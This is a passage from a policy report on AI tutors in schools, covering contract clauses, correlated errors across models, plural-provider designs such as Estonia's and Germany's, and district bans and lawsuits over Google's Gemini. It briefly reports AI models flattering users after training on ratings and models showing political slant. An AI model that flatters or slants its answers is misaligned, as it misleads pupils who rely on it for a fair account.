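The Federation defines high-risk systems as those that affect discipline, placement, grading or safety, or that monitor pupils. An AI tutor's account of the Civil War falls outside this definition, much as it falls outside the EU's. Both definitions focus on decisions made about a pupil. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent wrongful suspensions, but it does not cover the influence a model has by explaining things to everyone.

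The proposed contract clauses are more useful. They would entitle districts to an independent audit, yearly performance updates, a list of the supplier's subcontractors, and their own data in portable form, and would let them end the contract after material failures. A district could word the audit clause to cover political slant. None of the core clauses requires a supplier to give notice before replacing a model or changing a default, although the memo notes that AI systems change after purchase.

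The Federation also wants approval for AI tools to lapse after three years unless the district renews it on evidence of accuracy, fairness and educational benefit. That would give districts a regular chance to reconsider, but a district that can't afford to switch to another tool might renew anyway. The approved list could save small districts from doing a full review, but the memo acknowledges the danger that large companies with compliance departments will find it easiest to get on the list.

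*Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model bill for state legislators from the education policy group ExcelinEd, applies to AI tools that interact directly with pupils, so it would cover an ordinary AI tutor. It defines an impact assessment as including accuracy, fairness and bias testing. ExcelinEd has since broadened the proposal to digital tools for pupils generally.

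There doesn't seem to be a widely used standard contract that covers changes in an AI model's behaviour, but there is one for privacy. Suppliers in California can sign it, and the California Student Privacy Alliance keeps a searchable database of those that have signed, so a district with 800 pupils doesn't have to negotiate privacy terms from scratch. Adding a page about model changes to an agreement like this would probably help small districts more than sending them another checklist.

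### Clauses a district could ask for

The wording below is only a starting point for a district's lawyer.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The supplier will give 60 days' written notice before replacing the model or changing a default that affects pupils. |
| Fixed version | The supplier will keep the same model version from August to June, except for urgent safety and security fixes. |
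| Separate switches | The district may turn off any AI feature without losing other features. |
| System prompts | The supplier will give the district its full system prompt and every later change. |
| Test access | The district or its auditor may run automated tests through pupil accounts and publish the results. |
| Data export | The district may download pupils' work, chat logs and teachers' instructions at any time in a common format. |
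| Exit help | The supplier will keep the service running for 90 days after the contract ends and help move the data. |
| Termination | If the supplier changes the terms, model or defaults to the district's disadvantage, the district may leave without penalty and recover prepaid fees. |

Procurement rules can require companies to notify schools before changing an AI product. This would protect districts from a repeat of August 2026, when Google gave schools six days' warning of the Gemini tab. European data-protection law already requires a company handling pupils' data to tell the school before it brings in a new subcontractor, and the school may object. If the maker of an AI tutor switches from OpenAI's model to Google's, the school should therefore hear about it in advance, provided Google will process personal data. The European rule doesn't apply when a company updates its own model.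 Giving notice takes little effort, since a company can send one email to every customer. A small district probably couldn't make Google agree to a notice period, but it would benefit from one that a larger buyer obtained.

A contract can require the supplier to keep the same version of its model, except for urgent repairs. An audit in September reveals little about the answers pupils get in March if the supplier replaces the model in between. A small district has a fair chance of getting this promise from a learning company that rents its model, but no maker of a general school chatbot appears to have made it publicly. Because a supplier could call almost any update an urgent safety fix, the district should ask for a written list of what changed.

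**Separate switches.** This clause deals with bundling, and Google has accepted only half of it, since schools still won't be able to have Search without AI. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported in November that Los Angeles was reviewing that policy. A contract can't promise a switch until someone has built it, and Google won't build one for a district with three schools. But once a switch exists, small districts can use it too, so they have a stake in what large districts negotiate.

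**System prompts.** A district that could read the system prompt might spot a political instruction like the ones someone added to Grok's in 2025. Anthropic and xAI publish the prompts for their own apps. The federal order lets suppliers show openness by disclosing their system prompts, so a company that sells to federal agencies may already have the documents, and even a small district can ask for them. Learning companies are likely to be more reluctant, because the prompt may be a large part of what they have built. They might let an independent auditor read it in confidence, which would protect their work but leave parents relying on the auditor.

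**Test access.** Procurement rules could require suppliers to let a district test their models for political slant and publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have let government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release, but there is no well-known case of a school district getting permission to test for slant and publish what it finds. The testing would add little work for a supplier, since the audit described earlier needs only about 2,400 prompts for a district of 50,000 pupils. Suppliers are more likely to object to publication. A small district would have to rely on a state or a cooperative to negotiate access.

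**Data export.** Allentown's school district insists that chat logs and everything else its users generate remain its exclusive property. The district uses Gemini among other products, but States Newsroom doesn't report whether Google accepted that exact wording. Ownership is of little use if the logs arrive as thousands of unsorted files, so the format matters as much as the right. A data export clause is one of the easier ones for a small district to get, and much of it is already law in the EU.

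**Exit help.** Six days after Ed went offline, AllHere's chief technology officer wrote that he had stayed on with a very small team to support "an orderly transition". A bankrupt supplier may be unable to provide even that. A district needs no special expertise to hold back part of each payment until the supplier has delivered the work. It can also ask for escrow, in which an independent firm keeps a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier fails. Escrow would help less with a chatbot than with an ordinary program, because the district would still need staff to run the chatbot and an account with the company whose model it used.

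American public bodies often have a general right to end contracts early, and the Danish regulator required municipalities to have a narrower version of it. Chalkbeat's *Ed tech marketing emails bombard superintendents* mentions a district with 12,000 pupils that backed out of a contract with a data company. The right is much easier to get than to use, because a district still has to pay to switch products and retrain staff.

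Unlike most termination clauses, the federal order makes a supplier pay the cost of removing a model if it breaks the contract and fails to fix the breach. A district could ask for a similar term covering changes to the product that the district opposes. A company competing for a large paid contract might agree, but a company giving its chatbot away has little reason to, because the district has no fees to recover and no future payments to withhold.

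## Whether several providers give pupils several views

A right to leave a contract does little for a school that has no other model to use. A plural-provider requirement, under which schools must have models from more than one company available, would give it an alternative. Supporters hope that pupils would also get more than one account of the Civil War, but that depends on whether different companies' models really differ.

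Teachers' leanings partly cancel out across a country, but a single model's leaning does not. Using several models restores some of this effect, but less if they make mistakes on the same questions (correlated errors).

### The argument against monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same crop risk losing all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) first applied this argument formally to algorithms, and found that relying on the same algorithm can cause harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail.

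In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own recruiter, it gets a new ranking, which may avoid a mistake in the first one.

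Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for recruiters of any given accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that would give two firms worse hires on average if both used it than if both kept their recruiters. Each firm would still do better by adopting the algorithm, whether or not the other did. The proof requires two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking must still be better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

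The theorem doesn't apply directly to schools, because they don't compete for a good answer the way firms compete for a good candidate. But schools face a similar conflict between individual and collective choices. Each district can sensibly pick the model with the best test scores, and the whole country may then end up with one model.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They note that discrimination may be easier to find when one algorithm makes every decision. The same is true of slant when all pupils use one model, because a single audit would cover them all.

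They took the loss of information more seriously. In one of their simulations, people chose between two options, always taking whichever had the better record so far. When everyone shared the same records, a run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option permanently. Groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often. By analogy, if every school chatbot teaches by asking questions, nobody may find out that some pupils learn more when the chatbot explains first.

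A single system could avoid part of this loss by combining several models. Hedden and Raghavan show that such a combination can match or beat separate models, though it may be too expensive to build. Combining models helps when there is a right answer to find, but a system that blended several accounts of the Civil War would still give every pupil the same blended account.

### How many independent models a group is worth

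Statisticians can express correlated sources as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Three models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4 independent models.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for votes that are either right or wrong. If one vote has variance v, the average of k votes with pairwise correlation ρ has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, and the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The effective number is the n that makes these two variances equal.

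| Number of models | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between models is 0.6, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to fewer than two independent models. A ministry deciding between five suppliers and ten should therefore worry more about how different the suppliers' models are than about how many suppliers it has.

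The formula assumes that all the models have the same error rate and equal weight, and that every pair has the same correlation. It also describes an average, but a pupil normally reads one model's answer. Errors cancel out across the country, when different pupils use different models.

Suppose a model's lean on a topic is equally likely to go either way and typically changes the views of 2 pupils in 100. If 10 million pupils use one model, the typical net shift is 200,000 pupils. If they are split equally among three models whose leans are independent, the net shift falls to about 115,000. If the leans of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to about 171,000.

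This calculation assumes that the models have no shared lean. If they all favour the same side, so does their average, however many models the schools use.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Seventy-one of them answered a set of questions with four possible answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time.

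The 60 percent figure is an agreement rate and can't go into the formula as ρ. Another of the researchers' tests gives a figure closer to ρ. They had 20 models rate how well people's résumés fitted various jobs, then compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors of models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Two models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did two accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Schools that buy only the most accurate models may therefore get less variety.

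Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The same method gave 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes for people, depending on the test.

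Adding many more models hardly helped. On the same kinds of test, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when they counted only right and wrong answers. When they instead measured how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, the same models were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. An effective number therefore depends on what researchers measure.

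With correlations between 0.33 and 0.65, three models are equivalent to 1.3 to 1.8 independent ones. None of these studies used history homework, so the range is only a rough guide for schools.

The correlations also depend on how much agreement researchers would expect from unrelated models. Two pupils who have never met are both likely to fail the hardest question in an exam because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan allowed for the difficulty of each question. The excess agreement between models then shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own failures. If all the models share a blind spot, this method treats the questions in it as hard and doesn't count the shared errors as excess agreement. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained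 only a small part of the gap between the group's accuracy and that of independent voters.

The reason two models make the same mistake matters less to a school than to researchers. Whether the question is hard or the models learned from the same websites, a pupil who checks one against the other will find that mistake twice.

### Choosing models that differ

Some pairs of models are much more alike than others, which an average doesn't show. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared the deviations in models' responses across 62 tasks. Among eight of the models, the average correlation was 0.90, so an average pair would count as 1.05 independent views. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.12, so that pair would count as almost 1.8. This is one result on one set of tasks, and Claude and Gemini deviated less than the others.

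Company names are an unreliable guide to which models make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Two Qwen models of different sizes made errors that were less alike.

Measuring the models works better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. If two answers share many patterns, the program needs little extra space to store the second one. Pairs of models with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests. Groups of five models chosen for having few shared patterns gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of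 similar ability. The method needs only the models' answers, so a ministry could use it without the suppliers' help.

Li and colleagues found that the most accurate models never made the best group. Replacing at most two of the top five or seven with models ranked 15th or lower made the group's errors more varied and its majority vote slightly more accurate. The models they removed had been duplicating other strong models.

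### Similar essays and similar politics

Most schoolwork about contested subjects has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river.

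Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will always look more alike than answers to unrelated ones. Even answers that expressed different ideas typically scored about 0.7 for similarity because they were about the same thing. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. In their own test, 80 percent of the metaphors for time still involved a river. But neither team collected answers from people, so it is unknown whether a class of thirteen-year-olds would write more varied answers.

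Similar wording can also hide different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined programs that people entered in coding contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike over that period, but Burtch found no sign that the approaches did. Two essays about secession could likewise share half their phrases and reach different conclusions.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's 2026 election. It combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing the request, which gave 24,717 prompts in Swedish for each model. All six models were closer to the Social Democrats than to any of the other seven parties in parliament, so a Swedish school that bought from all six suppliers would still have models closest to the same party.

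*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, too close to zero to distinguish from no lean, and its scores varied far more from one scenario to the next. An American school district that used Claude and wanted a second political outlook would therefore gain more by adding Grok than by adding another of the seven. But Grok's instructions went wrong three times in 2025, so the district would need to consider more than political distance.

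### When several brands use one model

A school may believe it has several views because it has several products. Suppose pupils divide equally among eight tutors, of which six run on company A's model and two on company B's. Company A's model then answers 75 percent of the questions. Economists convert shares like these into an equivalent number of equal-sized competitors by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares:

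1 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6

The eight brands are worth 1.6 equally used models, and any correlation between A and B reduces the variety further.

Each tutor's maker writes its own system prompt, which adds some variety. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that label products for online shops, combined models and prompts into 21 judges. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. A new prompt added less variety than a new model family did. The same is probably true of school tutors, whose prompts rarely mention secession.

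Even a supplier with its own model may offer less variety than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had publicly described a connection. A rule requiring several providers should therefore count models rather than brands, and make suppliers disclose which model they use and when they change it.

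### Ways to offer more than one model

Schools and governments can organise a choice of models in several ways, which differ mainly in who does the choosing.

| Design | Who chooses the model | Closest case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several suppliers | The ministry or school, or each teacher | Estonia | Staff have to learn and check every product |
| Gateway | The government that runs it | Germany, New South Wales | The government becomes the single gatekeeper |
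| Choice screen | The pupil or school | Web browsers in the EU | People may pick the most familiar or most flattering model |
| Approved list | Schools, from products the ministry has passed | South Korea | Products may differ only in brand |
| Common technical standards | Schools, part by part | The Netherlands | Large companies can control a part that everyone needs |

Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, began with contracts for more than one product. It listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the companies it was negotiating with. According to Apolitical, every upper secondary teacher has had free access to the premium versions of both ChatGPT and Gemini since August 2025, and 71 percent had activated their accounts by March 2026.

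Pupils' access has been less varied. The Innovator reported after an October 2025 summit that the programme had agreements with OpenAI and Google for adapted versions and aimed to offer both. But in May 2026, about half of Estonia's 20,000 upper secondary pupils were using the platform developed with OpenAI, Fintech Baltic reported. It is unclear how many pupils also have Gemini. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported in November 2026 that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools this school year.

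Having two possible suppliers may have helped Estonia set terms. It insisted that the companies not train their models on pupils' conversations, and that the pupils' app recognise warning signs and direct pupils to Estonian support services. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* adds that the programme works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the models' Estonian and their cultural accuracy. Estonian has only about a million speakers, but Estonia got these terms from two of the world's largest AI suppliers, for whom the programme is also good publicity.

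Germany has a gateway, a publicly run service through which pupils reach several companies' models. It was called telli until May 2026, when it was renamed AIS.chat because of a trademark problem. heise's *Chatbot for schools* describes it as a layer between users and models from companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Teachers can upload documents, build exercises around them and share the exercises with pupils through a link.

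FWU, the media institute of the 16 German states, runs the service for them. FWU's *Neuer Name für den KI-Chatbot* (2026) explains that each state decides which models to offer and how many. The software is open source, so anyone can inspect it, and the models run only on servers in the EU. By August 2026 the service was available in 12 states and had added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to its models from OpenAI and Meta, according to FWU's (2026) announcement of access for teachers in Saxony-Anhalt.

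The gateway's main advantage over separate contracts is that adding Claude required no new accounts and no new screen for teachers to learn. Sixteen governments now make the choice instead of a company. In Berlin, the education ministry is legally the operator, according to a reply published by the state parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin). Voters can hold a minister responsible for the gateway's instructions, but a minister also has more reason than most companies to care how a chatbot describes the government.

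**Australia.** New South Wales built its own tool, NSWEduChat, and tried it in 16 schools in early 2024. It is now open to all public school pupils in Years 5 to 12. Pupils can use it only in a student mode that asks open-ended questions instead of just giving answers, according to the NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat*. Pupils can use other AI tools on the department's networks only if the department has assessed and approved them.

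Everingham reports in *NSW rolls out EduChat AI tool to all public school students* that NSWEduChat uses a blend of models. EducationHQ describes an "orchestrator" that selects the most effective and efficient model for each request. The department can therefore replace a supplier without pupils noticing. But using several suppliers doesn't give pupils several views to compare, because they can't tell which model answered and the department's system prompt and filters apply to every answer.

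Neighbouring South Australia developed its EdChat tool with one partner, Microsoft, and announced that all public secondary pupils would get it from late 2025 (South Australia's Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025)). A government can own the interface pupils use and still depend on one company for the content it shows them.

No school system seems to have tried a choice screen for AI models, but the EU made Microsoft offer Windows users a choice of web browsers from 2010. A software update then left the screen out for 14 months, and in 2013 the European Commission fined the company €561 million. A school regulator would have to keep checking that the screen appeared. It would also have to decide which models to list and in what order, since many people pick the first name they recognise.

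South Korea's education ministry approved 76 AI textbooks from several private publishers in late 2024, for maths, English and computing. Schools began using them in March 2025, and about a third took part. Teachers and parents complained about errors, extra work and screen time. In August 2025 parliament reclassified the products from official textbooks to optional supplementary material, and the publishers lost much of the market they had invested in.

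An approved list can give schools a real choice, as it does with printed books, but only if publishers believe the market will last. The figure of 76 also does not show how many models the products used. Maths and English exercises raise few contested questions, so the Korean experience is better evidence about managing such a list than about variety of views. The twelve tools on the United Arab Emirates' list come closer to a choice between general chatbots.

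The Dutch argument for common technical standards is that a school should be able to replace one part of its system without replacing the rest. For an AI tutor, this would require common formats for logins, teachers' instructions and the record of what each pupil has learned. A new supplier could then take over a class in an afternoon, and a small company could compete without building a whole school platform.

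Google and Microsoft got round the earlier Dutch rules by becoming the services that pupils use to sign in. Germany's gateway avoids this by using VIDIS, a publicly run login service that connects to the states' school portals. A standard for models would need a similar service, because whoever controls the login can make every rival slightly harder to reach.

### What a second model costs

The costs below are again assumptions. If the example district of 50,000 pupils adds a second chatbot, training the teachers costs $350,000 and auditing the model costs $55,000 a year, as in the earlier examples. A privacy and security review takes another 200 hours at $75 an hour. The total over five years is $640,000, or $2.56 per pupil per year, before any licence fees.

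A gateway saves most of the teacher training because the screen stays the same, and a state needs to review and audit each model only once. But running it takes staff, and twenty people at $100,000 each would cost a state with a million pupils $2 per pupil per year. The state would also pay for every answer, while companies often give schools their own chatbots free. At half a cent per answer, 500 questions a year would add $2.50 per pupil.

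The second model may also be worse than the first. In one of Kohli's tests, the best single model was right 84 percent of the time, while the majority vote of all nine was right only 78 percent of the time. Where there is a right answer, as in most maths homework, a school does better by giving everyone the best model. A district could use one model for maths and offer several for history and civics, where a second account is more useful.

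If pupils choose for themselves, many will pick the model that writes the essay for them, and suppliers will notice. A model that flatters pupils would also do well, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that users' ratings can make a model more flattering. Pupils might also choose the model that shares their family's politics. The models' political leanings would then partly cancel out in the national average, but each child would hear only one side.

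A gateway could avoid this by assigning models to classes at random and rotating them each term. Random assignment would also let researchers compare what pupils believe after a year with different models. Parents would need to know about such a study and be able to refuse. For essays on contested subjects, the gateway could show answers from two models side by side, at twice the price per question. Of these arrangements, only this one ensures that each pupil sees more than one model's account.

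### Bargaining power and variety of views

Having more than one supplier can improve a school's bargaining position even if the models are nearly identical. A supplier can worsen its terms by almost as much as it would cost the school to leave, so a school that can switch for less money is better protected. In the earlier example, replacing everything except the laptops cost $62 per pupil, while replacing only the chatbot cost $7. A gateway lowers the cost further. The second model can help even if it answers few questions, provided the first supplier believes the school could switch to it quickly.

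Having several providers helps schools most with prices, privacy terms and notice of changes, and less with what the model says. A Swedish school that disliked its model's political lean could threaten to move to any of the other five, but the threat would be weak because the same party was closest to all six. The school would need a model with a different lean or a supplier willing to change its defaults.

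Variety of views therefore needs a separate test. A district could ask both models about the topics from its audit, score which side each answer favours and calculate the correlation between the two models' scores. At a correlation of 0.9, the second model adds almost no variety, and at 0.3 the two are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The district should also check each model's average score, because two models can differ from topic to topic and still lean the same way overall.

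Schools looking for models that differ could turn to developers in other countries, but the laws in those countries also shape the models. Adding a Chinese model that avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings would increase the measured variety among a school's models but make its history lessons worse.

Schools may get more variety by changing their prompts than by switching suppliers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more varied. They didn't test political subjects, but a teacher could ask one model for the arguments that a secessionist, an abolitionist and an enslaved person might each have made in 1861. The same company's training would still shape all three accounts, so it would help to compare them with documents from the time.

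## How districts can contest a supplier's choices

Changing what a supplier puts on every pupil's laptop requires action by a district, because a teacher who compares an AI model's answer with a document from 1861 changes only one lesson. Several American districts tried in the autumn of 2026. The table lists their options, starting with the one a supplier can undo most easily.

| Method | Who uses it | Results by early December 2026 | Main weakness |
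|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and settings | A district's technical staff | Los Angeles hides AI Overviews from pupils, and Chicago has promised to | A change to Google's results page can break the filter |
| Refusal | Officials or the school board | New York and Los Angeles have barred about 1.1 million pupils from most AI use at school | Pupils still have their phones |
| Joint bargaining | Associations of schools or districts | Google changed its data terms for Dutch schools; American districts have no such agreement | Members have to want the same thing and be able to leave |
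| Law | Parents, regulators and legislators | The American cases have only begun | Rulings take years and may not cover what a model tells pupils |

### Filters and settings

Los Angeles turned off AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, on pupils' devices at the start of the school year, but AI Overviews, the summaries above the links, stayed until November. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) describes their removal. On Friday 13 November, members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parents' group, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday the summaries had disappeared. The district announced nothing, so the group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens and then got officials to confirm the change. The district called the suspension temporary and probably carried it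 out with another company's tool.

Google had said that AI Overviews were an integral part of Search. The filter disproves this only in a narrow sense, because it hides the summary, which is what worried the parents, but leaves in place whatever AI Google uses to find and rank pages. Hundreds of Google employees also signed a petition in November asking the company to let schools turn off AI features while keeping Search, so they presumably thought it was possible.

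Other districts are copying the idea. Fairfax County, Virginia, has reportedly written browser plug-ins that remove the summaries. On 3 December Chicago's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told a board committee that his staff would update the district's filters that night, test them for a week and then block the summaries in every school. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reports that Wagner's office has also begun talking to other search companies, which he didn't name.

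A filter like this has to recognise the summary on Google's page, so it can fail whenever Google redesigns the page. It is also unclear whether Google will tolerate such filters once its new policy takes effect in early 2027. A district's ability to drop Google Search altogether therefore matters more than the filter. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," Jack Kelanic, the chief information officor in Los Angeles, told the committee. The technical change could plausibly happen that fast, though teachers would need longer to adjust. TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) reported a similar message from Chicago in November.

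Google has already partly backed down. According to *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026), the company first announced that schools refusing Gemini would lose Search. Within a week it dropped that condition but kept the one about AI Overviews. Some of this apparent retreat may have been a clarification, since the employees' petition complained about how the press had reported the decision.

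### Refusing the product

The bans in the two largest districts cover different pupils. New York City has blocked AI for about 600,000 pupils, from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade, and allows high school pupils to use it only for specific purposes. Los Angeles has banned it in every grade, but only on school devices. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that software blocks all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets. Both bans run for the 2026–27 school year, while officials write longer-term policies.

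Neither moratorium is as complete as it sounds. New York still permits tightly controlled high school pilots, both districts continue to teach about AI, and pupils can use any chatbot they like at home (Ross, 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*).

The bans may also be short-lived. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York followed in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). This time, though, the districts must answer to organised parents. According to *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026), the bans grew out of campaigns by parents, teachers and other residents.

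In August 2026, Chicago teachers learned that their district had scrapped a plan to give high school pupils Gemini through Google Classroom. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a nonprofit that had been urging parents to write in, called this a "rapid reversal" and suggested it had helped. But officials said they had decided in May, after the district's AI committees questioned whether schools were ready and teachers in three schools had tried the chatbot. *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (Eng, 2026) adds that individual schools may still get Gemini, and that younger pupils are keeping an AI reading tool called Amira.

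Chicago's position could harden in January, when its new 21-member school board takes office. At least 11 of the members elected in November have signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI. If all 11 keep their word, they will have a majority of one.

In October the school board of Frederick County voted 6–1 to ban pupils' use of AI from pre-kindergarten to twelfth grade, with exceptions for lessons about AI and for pupils with disabilities (TechSpot, *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI*, 2026). The district had only just begun letting middle and high school pupils use Gemini with a teacher's permission. Its director of curriculum said Gemini was the only tool the district had evaluated that met the state's standards for safety and privacy. Board members objected that nobody had warned parents and that teachers couldn't switch Gemini off on pupils' devices.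 An elected board can therefore reject a product even after it passes a privacy review.

It is hard to say how far the bans changed Google's behaviour, because the company was also facing bad publicity and questions from Congress when it reversed its August default. The two bans covered 1.1 million pupils, about 3 percent of the 35 million American children who, according to the parents now suing Google, use its school products. Bans on that scale alone wouldn't have forced Google to reverse the default, but it had reason to fear that other districts would follow.

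### Bargaining together

Chicago is working on its AI policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of about 80 large urban districts. These districts teach seven to eight million pupils, roughly a fifth of the 35 million. Public accounts so far describe a shared policy but no joint negotiation with Google.

The Dutch got further because they started with a detailed study of what Google Workspace did with personal data. SIVON, the school boards' cooperative, and SURF, its counterpart for universities, commissioned the study, which listed the serious risks one by one. The cooperatives took the list to the Dutch data-protection regulator, which issued a warning in 2021 that set Google a deadline, and Google agreed to new terms that summer. The cooperatives then turned to Chromebooks, and from August 2023 Google offered Dutch schools a version of the laptops' operating system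 and browser in which it handled data on the schools' instructions.

SURF has since tried this with AI. In December 2024 it advised Dutch universities and colleges not to use Microsoft's Copilot because of privacy risks, including inaccurate statements about people. Microsoft made changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered its assessment of the risks but still urged caution. This is probably the closest any group of educational institutions has come to bargaining over a model's output. It worked because European law gives people a right to accurate personal data, but schools have no similar legal right to a fair account of secession.

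American districts lack a regulator of this kind, but they could jointly threaten to change search engines. They would also find it much easier to agree on an off switch than on content. Districts in Alabama and Massachusetts can both demand Search without AI Overviews, but their coalition might break up if they had to agree on what the model should say about the Civil War.

### Going to court and to regulators

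On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, in Marshall. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement by one of the groups behind the suit, lists Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind as defendants. The parents want the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of American pupils and their parents.

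They allege that Google knowingly marketed defective products to schools and used its dominant position to force AI on them, and that this harmed children's education, mental health and privacy. The alleged harms also include "sociocultural" and "political" ones, which are the part of the public dispute closest to this report's subject. No court has tested any of these allegations.

Faisal (2026), in *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products*, counts ten legal claims in the parents' complaint against Google. They include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, invasion of privacy and violation of a California law on companion chatbots. Another claim relies on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. The parents say Google violated their right to direct their children's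 upbringing. Since Google is a private company, they will presumably have to show that it acted together with public schools.

Product-liability claims look more familiar. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product-liability case against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. But that case concerned one boy and one chatbot, and the claims of a class of millions of pupils, with different ages, schools and settings, are harder to try together.

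The parents ask the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its school products, and they seek no damages. They also propose 11 alternatives in case the court won't go that far, according to Faisal. One would keep Gemini off until a parent gives verifiable consent, and another would let schools switch off AI in Search. Under the first, a school board that wanted Gemini would need permission from every family, while the second would let the board decide about AI in Search for all of them.

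ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that Google replied that it gives schools and educators "control over the technology in their classrooms", designs its tools for learning and not to maximise screen time, and would review the claims. Google hasn't yet answered in court.

On the same day, three Democratic members of Congress, Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal, led nearly 40 members in requesting federal investigations of Google. *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026) quotes their letter. They want the Justice Department to investigate whether Google is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for unfair or deceptive practices and breaches of privacy law. They also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to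 demand Search without AI. These too are accusations, though a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

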